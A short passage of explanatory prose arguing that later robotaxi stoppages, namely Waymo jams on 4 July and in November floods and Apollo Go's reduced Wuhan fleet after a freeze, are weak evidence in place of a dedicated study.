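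Later events are a poor substitute for such a study. Waymo's cars jammed again on 4 July and in the November floods, but crowds and water pose different problems from dark traffic signals, and the company may have prevented other stoppages without the public knowing. In Wuhan, a fall in stoppages after March would be weak evidence about the freeze's effects, because Apollo Go had almost no cars on the road for four months.
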